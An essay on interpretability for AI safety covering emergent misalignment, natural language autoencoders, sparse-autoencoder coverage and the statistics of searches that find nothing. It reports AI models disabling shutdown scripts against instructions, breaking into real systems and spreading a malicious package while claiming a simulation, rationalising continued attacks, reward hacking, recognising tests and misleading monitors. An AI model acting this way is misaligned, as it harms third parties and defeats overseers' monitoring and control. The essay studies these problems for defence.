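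In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the internal cause of this misalignment. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with these features to see which ones affected misalignment.

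The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the model trained on harmful examples give fewer. These results are much better evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment than its increased activity alone. They suggest that the harmful examples strengthened a general way of speaking that the model had already learned from earlier training text, although the examples may also have caused the bad behaviour in other ways.

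Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour, and this repair didn't use the feature. Ordinary questions had also revealed the problem, so studying the model's internals mainly helped explain it. Monitoring the feature may also provide a warning, since in some mixtures of good and bad training data it became more active before the behavioural tests showed any misalignment.

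Researchers can find such a direction without a sparse autoencoder. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared a smaller open model's average activations during misaligned and aligned answers. Removing the difference from the model's activations sharply reduced misaligned behaviour, even in versions of the model that had learned it from other datasets. The autoencoder's advantage is that its features come with example texts, which help researchers infer what a direction represents.

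Developers would prefer to stop a model from learning the bad behaviour in the first place. Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), aims to do this without changing the training examples. It has three steps:

1. Researchers find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, and look at the texts that activate them.
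2. They choose the directions that represent concepts they don't want the model to use.
3. They train the model while removing those directions from its activations, so the training can't reward the model for using them.

If the unwanted directions are $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the third step replaces an activation $h$ with:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i^\top h)\, v_i$$

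For example, removing the unwanted direction $(1, 0)$ from the activation $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Once training is finished, the model runs without any removal. When Casademunt and colleagues trained models on insecure code this way, the models gave misaligned answers about a tenth as often and still learned the coding task about as well.

Concept ablation depends on people recognising the unwanted concepts in advance. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) also reduces emergent misalignment, but without looking inside the model. It adds an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Concept ablation is more useful when developers can't change the training data or don't know how to describe the unwanted behaviour in words.

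### Turning activations into text

A direction or a feature still needs a person to interpret it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) tries to skip this step by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the language model they wanted to study. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and the researchers measured success as the share of variation it reproduces:

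$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Before this training, both copies were trained on short summaries of texts, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description could score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that carries information through word choice or the order of the points. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the descriptions seem to convey information mostly through their ordinary meaning.

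NLAs helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data included questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. Finding this data is one of the better checks on an NLA, because the data exists independently of how anyone interprets the activations.

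In another case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

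The descriptions contain many invented details, and further training didn't make these less common. When the researchers ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records, its description included a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more often right than isolated ones. Removing a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

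All these tests concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model "thinks" of the text matter more for finding harmful features, but nobody can check them as directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such claims change when they should. They measured how often NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 indicated that it recognised a test. The rate was higher in tests than in ordinary use, and fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The pattern held even in conversations where the model almost never mentioned being tested.

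The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The researchers took descriptions from 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation as showing recognition if any of them indicated it. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, about 5% of conversations would count by chance. With a 1% chance, about 39% would. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research summaries, reports that the measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 test sets, including 7 on which the model never mentioned a test. The rate for ordinary use was 4%. A test set at 6% would be only slightly above that, so the changes after rewriting are more convincing than the number of test sets above 5%.

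NLAs may be most useful for suggesting where to look. AI agents with an NLA were better than agents with other tools at finding why the model with a hidden objective misbehaved, and could succeed without the model's training data. The tests of the descriptions' accuracy don't show the same advantage over black-box methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests.

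Anthropic's Jacobian lens also turns activations into words, but it lists single words instead of writing sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in a collection of texts, then uses the average to translate an activation in the middle of the network.

Some positions give very noisy results, which corrupt the average. In October 2026 Anthropic published preliminary results on an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each one, and gives little or no weight to clusters that produce poor results. It also filters out words that tend to appear for no good reason. It was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But the need for the filter shows that the original lens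 could output words for concepts the model wasn't using.

### What the internals added in the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was told to obtain a secret from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

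Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Because the model appeared to believe this, Anthropic treated the incidents on July 30 as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its written statements. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

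Most of the support for this came from text. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results, while the original had clearly called only 1% real. Part of the gap comes from the question, because the copies had to answer it, while the original ignored the issue for 27% of the results. But the original described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so its silence can't explain the whole gap.

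The researchers also edited the record and let the model continue from there. Adding more evidence that the target was real, just before the model committed to uploading the package, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as without the evidence. When an added line stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

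The interpretability tools tested only whether the model's activations contained doubts that it didn't write down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. An NLA gave a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model's writing referred to a simulation, with no such doubts in the nearby text.

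Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. NLAs start by learning to summarise texts, so the NLA's description of a payment page as real may only summarise what is on the page. It would be useful to compare how often the same NLA gives this signal in an exercise that really is simulated.

Anthropic points out a similar problem with the model's answers to follow-up questions. In 2,430 answers, Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. Of these, 103 (4%) showed consistent signs of rationalisation, such as the NLA describing the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was arguing that it was in a simulation, so the NLA may simply have described that argument.

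A second incident involved an unreleased research model that attacked the systems of unrelated companies. The tools found signs of rationalisation at one point in the model's written reasoning, after it had established that its internet access was real, but no other evidence of hidden doubts. Researchers later asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of 300 answers, it said it would not but then continued with the task anyway, and 10 of these answers showed consistent signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

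That comparison may rest on very few answers, since only 15 others of the 300 said the model would not proceed. If those 15 were the whole comparison group and signs occurred at the same underlying rate of 10 in 210, there would still be a 48% chance of finding none among them.

Researchers needed only the text to investigate a third model, Claude Opus 4.7. It had attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target, and it called the website real in its written reasoning. When asked, it usually said it was authorised to access the site. They then tested whether its behaviour depended more on how real the company seemed or on whether access was permitted. The model accessed the company's system about 69% of the time, and adding a registration record that showed a years-old business hardly changed this. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%,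 and most of that access was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But in the Mythos 5 case, accepting the written reasoning led to the mistaken conclusion in July. The edited records helped correct that conclusion more than the model's internals did, because they showed what the model did when the evidence changed.

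### A shutdown case that needed no internals

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also used changes to the prompt to explain why some models had prevented a shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script to finish the problems, even though their instructions were to allow the shutdown. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation, which would be an important harmful feature to find.

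In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda read what Gemini 2.5 Pro had written while working on the problems it was given. Gemini treated finishing them as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle, so they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems. Gemini then stopped resisting. The same change worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

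A search for a "self-preservation" direction might have found a convincing candidate, because a model reading about its own shutdown probably represents the idea in its activations. The changed prompt tested the explanation more directly and took much less work. It doesn't settle every case of resistance, however. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, still sometimes interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to.

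Few of the investigations that used model internals also tried a rival method on the same question from the start. Black-box repairs for emergent misalignment worked, and nobody knows how much of the Sonnet 4.5 result more realistic tests would have revealed. Researchers also chose which cases to study and publish, so the successes don't show how often the same tools find nothing useful. There is often good evidence that these features affect behaviour, but much less that reading internals was the best way to find them.

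### Reasoning that models no longer write out

Black-box methods work well on these cases partly because the models wrote so much down, and this may not last. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), which explains a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that these trends make it more urgent to monitor models' activations directly.

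Even while written reasoning is still available, it can also mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead.

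Some such monitors already exist. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model cheats to score well on a task instead of doing it as intended. Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, says the probes can detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. A monitor can work even if the signal doesn't cause the cheating, as long as the two still occur together in new situations.

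Lindsey argues that white-box monitoring is needed, but doesn't show that it is reliable enough to replace written reasoning. Lindsey asks researchers to improve and evaluate these techniques as well as deploy them. Evaluation may become harder as models write less, because researchers have so far relied on written reasoning and follow-up answers to judge whether an NLA's description is plausible.

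## What a search that finds nothing can show

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know that it has no serious flaws, and finding a few doesn't establish this. If a team adds the hospital's token to ordinary X-rays and the pneumonia scores rise, it has shown that the classifier has at least one spurious feature, without needing to know anything else about the network. To support the claim that the classifier has no spurious features, the team has to know how much of the network it has searched, because that claim covers the whole network. Targeted search then starts to require the coverage it was meant to avoid.

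Suppose a team has a list of 12 million features, checks 1,000 of them at random and finds none harmful. The team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the features on the list are harmful. But the list could still include almost 36,000 harmful features, and the check doesn't cover features that aren't on the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding as one of the risks of using interpretability for safety.

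### Listing every feature

One solution would be to list all of a network's features and check each one. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticizes this strategy and cites Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as one example of it. In superposition, a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons, but superposition means they first have to recover the directions, which sparse autoencoders try to do.

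A complete list of a network's features would let researchers rule out flaws across the whole network, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this hope "enumerative safety". The aim is to justify claiming that a model will remain safe in use, even in situations unlike its tests.

The list of features would not be enough on its own. A model trained on text about liars will have features for lying, and it needs them to follow the plot of a novel or recognise a scam. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. A useful safety claim would therefore have to describe how the model uses its features, for instance that no feature for deception affects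 its answers to users. Establishing that requires understanding the model's circuits as well as its features, which is close to a full explanation.

The strategy also assumes that everything a network does can be broken down into features. According to the essay, strong versions of this assumption are probably untrue, in which case someone could check every feature and still miss a harmful behaviour. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could justify releasing an advanced model, raises a related problem. Developers might use interpretability to argue that there is no dangerous reasoning anywhere inside the model, but their tools may be too coarse to detect it.

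### What sparse autoencoders miss

The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. About 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million words and word fragments, which left about 12 million in use. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The missing concepts tended to be rare. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appear in training text with whether each had its own feature. An autoencoder with 12 million working features had roughly an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears once in 12 million words. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion words would take about a billion features. The autoencoder may capture a missing concept through a combination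 of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But someone who checked the features one at a time wouldn't notice the concept.

This is a serious problem for a safety argument, because a harmful feature might respond only to a rare situation. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with planted features. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real networks, it recovered 43%, and all four designs recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

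Nobody knows how many features a large model has. In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that most of them might be a kind of "dark matter", too rare for existing methods to find. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that even a small model has perhaps a billion or more concepts. If that is right, 12 million features would be about 1% of the total. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features with their method would take much more computing power than training the model took.

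Researchers more often report how much of the variation in a network's activations an autoencoder reproduces. This was at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and some newer figures are above 99%. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that such figures can be very misleading. In many language models a few activations are enormous, so most of the variation lies along a single direction, and an autoencoder can get a high score by reproducing that direction well. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variation, then:

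$$\text{share unexplained outside that direction} \approx \frac{\text{share unexplained overall}}{1-w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is so close to 1 that the left-hand side is about 890 times the overall figure. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models they measured, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Handling the main direction separately reduced it in Qwen by about a third, to about 22%.

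These autoencoders had only four times as many features as the layer had activations, so larger ones would probably do better. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that part of the error stays roughly constant as autoencoders grow.

Even an accurate figure for the variation an autoencoder leaves unexplained wouldn't show how likely it is to have missed something harmful. A feature that is active in one conversation in a million adds almost nothing to the total variation, so an autoencoder could reproduce 99.9% of that variation and still lack the feature.

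### Different runs, different lists

A complete list should also be the same each time someone makes it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not an "exhaustive and universal list" of what the model uses.

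Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. By the same reasoning, each run would find about 30% of the features that exist. This estimate is too high if both runs miss the same rare features, and too low if they find the same information but divide it into different features.

There is evidence that training runs divide up the same information differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had an average 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Many features appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group rarely appeared in more than one. These unstable features were active less often, tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments, and had little effect on the model's predictions.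 They differed from run to run, but as a group they covered much the same region of the activations each time.

Delisle and Tan's results seem to contradict this. They ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions, and on average 47 of the top 50 did not reappear in another run. The cause was again the dominant direction, which each run rebuilt from a different set of features. When they handled that direction separately, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of the whole list did.

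The most important features may therefore be fairly stable once researchers correct for this effect. That helps a targeted search more than a claim that nothing is wrong. A feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations would look unimportant on average, so one run could easily find it and the next miss it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that researchers need artificial data, where they know the true features, to measure how many of them an autoencoder recovers.

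In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its researchers typically start from conversations in which a model behaves worryingly, then look at which autoencoder features were active. They don't generally use autoencoders as complete lists of a model's features. Starting from worrying conversations is a sensible way to investigate a known problem, but someone has to notice the behaviour first. Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that interpretability was very far from giving the confidence a safety argument would need, and the coverage figures from 2026 give little reason to revise that judgement.

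### How much an empty search lowers the risk

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let $p$ be the chance of a flaw before the search and $d$ the share of such flaws that the search finds. If the team investigates every flag and dismisses the false alarms, then:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a flaw, and a search finds it in 60% of the models that have it. The search finds the flaw in 12 models and finds nothing in the other 88, 8 of which are flawed. A model in which the search finds nothing therefore has an 8 in 88 chance of having the flaw, or about 9%.

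The 60% figure would normally come from tests on planted flaws, and natural flaws may be harder to find. The table shows how the answer changes and what happens when a team adds another search.

| Search | Share of flaws found | Chance of a flaw if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| One search | 60% | 9.1% |
| One search, natural flaws found half as often | 30% | 14.9% |
| One search, natural flaws found a quarter as often | 15% | 17.5% |
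| Two searches that miss flaws independently | 84% | 3.8% |
| Two searches that miss the same flaws | 60% | 9.1% |

A drop to a quarter is realistic, since the activation oracle's success rate fell by about that much when Szablewski and colleagues planted quirks in a more natural way. In that case, the developer would have learned almost nothing from a search that found nothing.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the search, so people who disagreed beforehand may still disagree afterward. If a search that detects 60% of flaws finds nothing, someone who put the chance of a flaw at 50% should lower it to 29%, while someone who put it at 2% should lower it to 0.8%.

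Getting from 20% down to 1% would take a search that finds about 96% of flaws. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises this difficulty in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asking whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed a circuit for deception. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest.

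This would repair the model instead of searching it, but the part they kept could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of features or in features with slightly wrong labels. With current tools, it would also make the model much worse, since even Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for a small model was only a rough copy.

The calculation also covers only the kinds of flaw for which someone has measured the detection rate. If there is a separate 5% chance of a flaw that the search can't detect, that chance stays at 5% however many times the search finds nothing. Such flaws can exist in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant flaws in certain networks that no efficient search can detect, even with access to all the weights.

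### Combining several imperfect checks

Safety claims don't have to be absolute. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, and wants developers to use it alongside other methods. Nanda also sees interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, useful because it may catch problems that other methods miss. By combining methods, a developer could greatly reduce the risk without fully explaining the model.

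How much several checks that find nothing can show depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together. They compared seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes.

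Nuclear engineers design for this problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that the layers of protection in a reactor must be independent so that a "common cause failure" can't defeat several at once. It adds that the chance of failure is harder to estimate for AI, partly because AI systems can fail in more varied ways than reactors.

Some reasons why several tests could miss the same problem are already known. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass every behavioural test, so ten such tests might provide little more evidence than one. Steering the model to suppress that recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds useful evidence because it doesn't depend on fooling the model.

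Using AI models to run the searches adds another shared cause of missed flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself. If the same model labels the autoencoder's features and runs the behavioural tests, it could miss the same flaw both times.

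A weak second search that fails for different reasons than the first can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats the first. In the worked example, the risk stays at 9.1% after a second search that finds 60% of flaws but misses the same ones as the first, and falls to 7.4% after one that finds only 20% of flaws, independently of the first.

The argument from several checks works only if a developer knows how often each check finds flaws like those that arise naturally, and how often it finds flaws that the other checks miss. Measuring both rates requires running all the checks on the same flawed models. Suppose two checks each miss 40 flaws out of 100. If they fail independently, about 16 flaws should escape both. If 35 escape both, the second check has caught only 5 of the 40 that the first one missed, and finding nothing with either check leaves the risk at 8%.

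Each check must also raise few enough false alarms that people can investigate every flag, since the calculation assumes they do. It must still work on the version of the model that people will use, including after any training that might have taught the model to hide the flaw.

None of this requires a full explanation, but it does require a collection of flaws like the ones developers worry about, and nobody can be sure of having one. Even then, the number of test cases limits what the results can show. If none of 100 flaws escapes both checks, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar flaws would, which is enough to bring a 20% risk below 1%. But no feasible number of tests could establish a figure as low as one in ten billion. To claim anything like that, a developer would need a reason to believe that the checks can't fail together, and finding one would probably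 take a much deeper understanding of the network.

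## What research groups have chosen to aim for, and why

Researchers who have worked towards a goal for years know about unpublished failed projects, so their decision to continue or stop is some evidence about whether the goal is achievable. In 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported moving away from full explanation, while a researcher at OpenAI defended that goal.

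This evidence is weak. A team that considers a goal achievable can still drop it because the work would take too long or because other people are already doing it. Companies also have reasons to favour research that helps with their own models. The groups don't judge independently either. Jack Lindsey, who wrote Anthropic's statement, had commented on a draft of DeepMind's a year earlier, and both Lindsey and DeepMind's Neel Nanda commented on the OpenAI researcher's draft. The groups' reasons are therefore more informative than the number of teams on each side.

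### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses projects by working backwards from its final aim, which is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

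A project starts with a "North Star", a goal that would bring the final aim closer, such as being able to tell whether a model that behaves badly is malicious or just confused. Researchers can't test this ability on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress toward the North Star. For example, they might try to find the hidden goal of a model organism, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They check a proxy task by asking whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

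They then start with the quickest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. They recommend spending a few days on these before building anything elaborate. Two members of the team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown this way, without looking inside the model.

Researchers can also pursue a project out of curiosity, but only for a limited time, often two weeks. They then have to show that what they learned helps with an objective task, even one they chose afterwards. If they can't find one, the team advises extending the deadline no more than once.

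The team cites its experience with sparse autoencoders as one of its main arguments for this procedure. For much of 2024, the researchers judged new designs by how accurately they reproduced activations with only a few active features. The designs improved, but nobody could say what a smaller, nonzero error meant, so the team learned little about whether autoencoders could make activations interpretable. It learned more by testing whether autoencoder features make better probes, and found that they mostly did not.

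That is a good argument for testing methods on tasks, but it doesn't show that full explanation is impossible. The team accepts that more ambitious goals might work with enough time and investment. Its impression is that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the legible structure but very little on the rest.

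The team also warns that its own method is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks instead of solving the underlying problem. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy might differ from the real goal, and to test their methods on different data.

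In its leading example, the team presents the roughly 8% rate of misalignment under steering as the rate that Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests had hidden, but the experiment didn't show that. If researchers treated a higher rate after steering as a sign of a better method, they could choose directions that make the model misbehave for other reasons.

In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's researchers say interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but poor at giving complete or precise explanations. They therefore look for uses that don't require high confidence in an explanation. When a model does something harmful, for example, they want evidence for or against a specific explanation of that incident, an approach they call "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". This avoids the problem of coverage, but it also means the work won't show that a model has no serious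 flaws.

They also want to use model internals to influence training, as concept ablation does. They note that such methods have to compete with getting better training data, which is simple and very effective.

### A defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, has defended the goal of full understanding in a personal capacity. Gao argues that knowing a network's mechanism can help researchers choose between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. This matters most if a model is scheming, since it may then behave just like an honest one during tests. Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer who can only make the program print messages learns a little from each run, while one with a debugger, which can pause the program and show its state, may quickly notice several wrong assumptions.

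The Sonnet 4.5 audit partly supports Gao's argument, since steering helped to explain the model's good behaviour. But the researchers only had to find and subtract a direction, not explain the rest of the model. The argument is therefore a good reason to look inside models, but targeted searches can do that too.

One of Gao's readers raised a more extreme case, in which a model encrypts its harmful thoughts and passes every behavioural test. A targeted search could fail because nobody knows what the encrypted thoughts look like. Full explanation has a clearer advantage here because it would have to account for them, but no existing method can fully explain a frontier model.

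Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

Some findings carry over to new kinds of network. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Researchers discovered them in transformers, and the finding influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of network, but it didn't help people check whether Mamba was safe.

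More detailed findings may not last as well, since even two small networks that learn the same addition task can use different algorithms. DeepMind's team thinks that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well, and suggests that people who expect a very different kind of AI should study topics that have stayed relevant across many kinds of network, such as superposition. This is a reason to look for general principles more than to explain any one model completely.

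Most interpretability methods study one pass through a network, which produces a single word or word fragment. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, with some randomness at every step, so explaining each pass would not necessarily explain the answer.

Targeted methods are also vulnerable to such changes. Google DeepMind's researchers expect that models will eventually reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Monitors that read written reasoning would then stop working. The researchers want to prepare replacements but don't know which of today's experimental models will resemble future models.

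Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress. But every method scores zero on the strictest tests, so they can't show which method is better, and researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao thinks researchers also have little incentive to use stricter tests, since their results will look no more impressive than older results on easier ones. Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

DeepMind's experience with autoencoders suggests that a measure of progress needs more than room for improvement, because the team kept improving its scores without finding out whether the method was useful. A better test is whether an explanation leads to correct predictions about new situations, as when Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would make their model forget a closing bracket. DeepMind's team also accepts such predictions as proxy tasks, so the two sides agree more on how to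 measure progress than on what to aim for.

Some newer results make full explanation look slightly more feasible. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, describes Goodfire's recent claim that neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire worked with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single role that could be described in words.

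If this holds up, researchers may be able to study neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder. But a small rise in average error could hide the loss of a rare and dangerous behaviour, and describing each neuron does not by itself explain how they work together. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the result applies to those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of it probably does.

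### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team also used to focus on full understanding, which meant breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

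One reason is that newer models write out less of their reasoning, which makes black-box monitoring less reliable. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so the team wants to predict what training will do.

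These reasons show that Anthropic needs help soon. They don't show that full explanation is impossible or that interpretability can provide the help. In the Mythos 5 investigation, edited records contributed more than activations.

Lindsey says the team will continue to do basic science, studying how models think and how their training generalises, including at levels of abstraction other than individual components. Anthropic's recent work includes a study of a "mental workspace" that holds thoughts Claude doesn't write down, and another of how emotion concepts function in a language model. Both studies address broad questions about how a model works without trying to account for every part of it.

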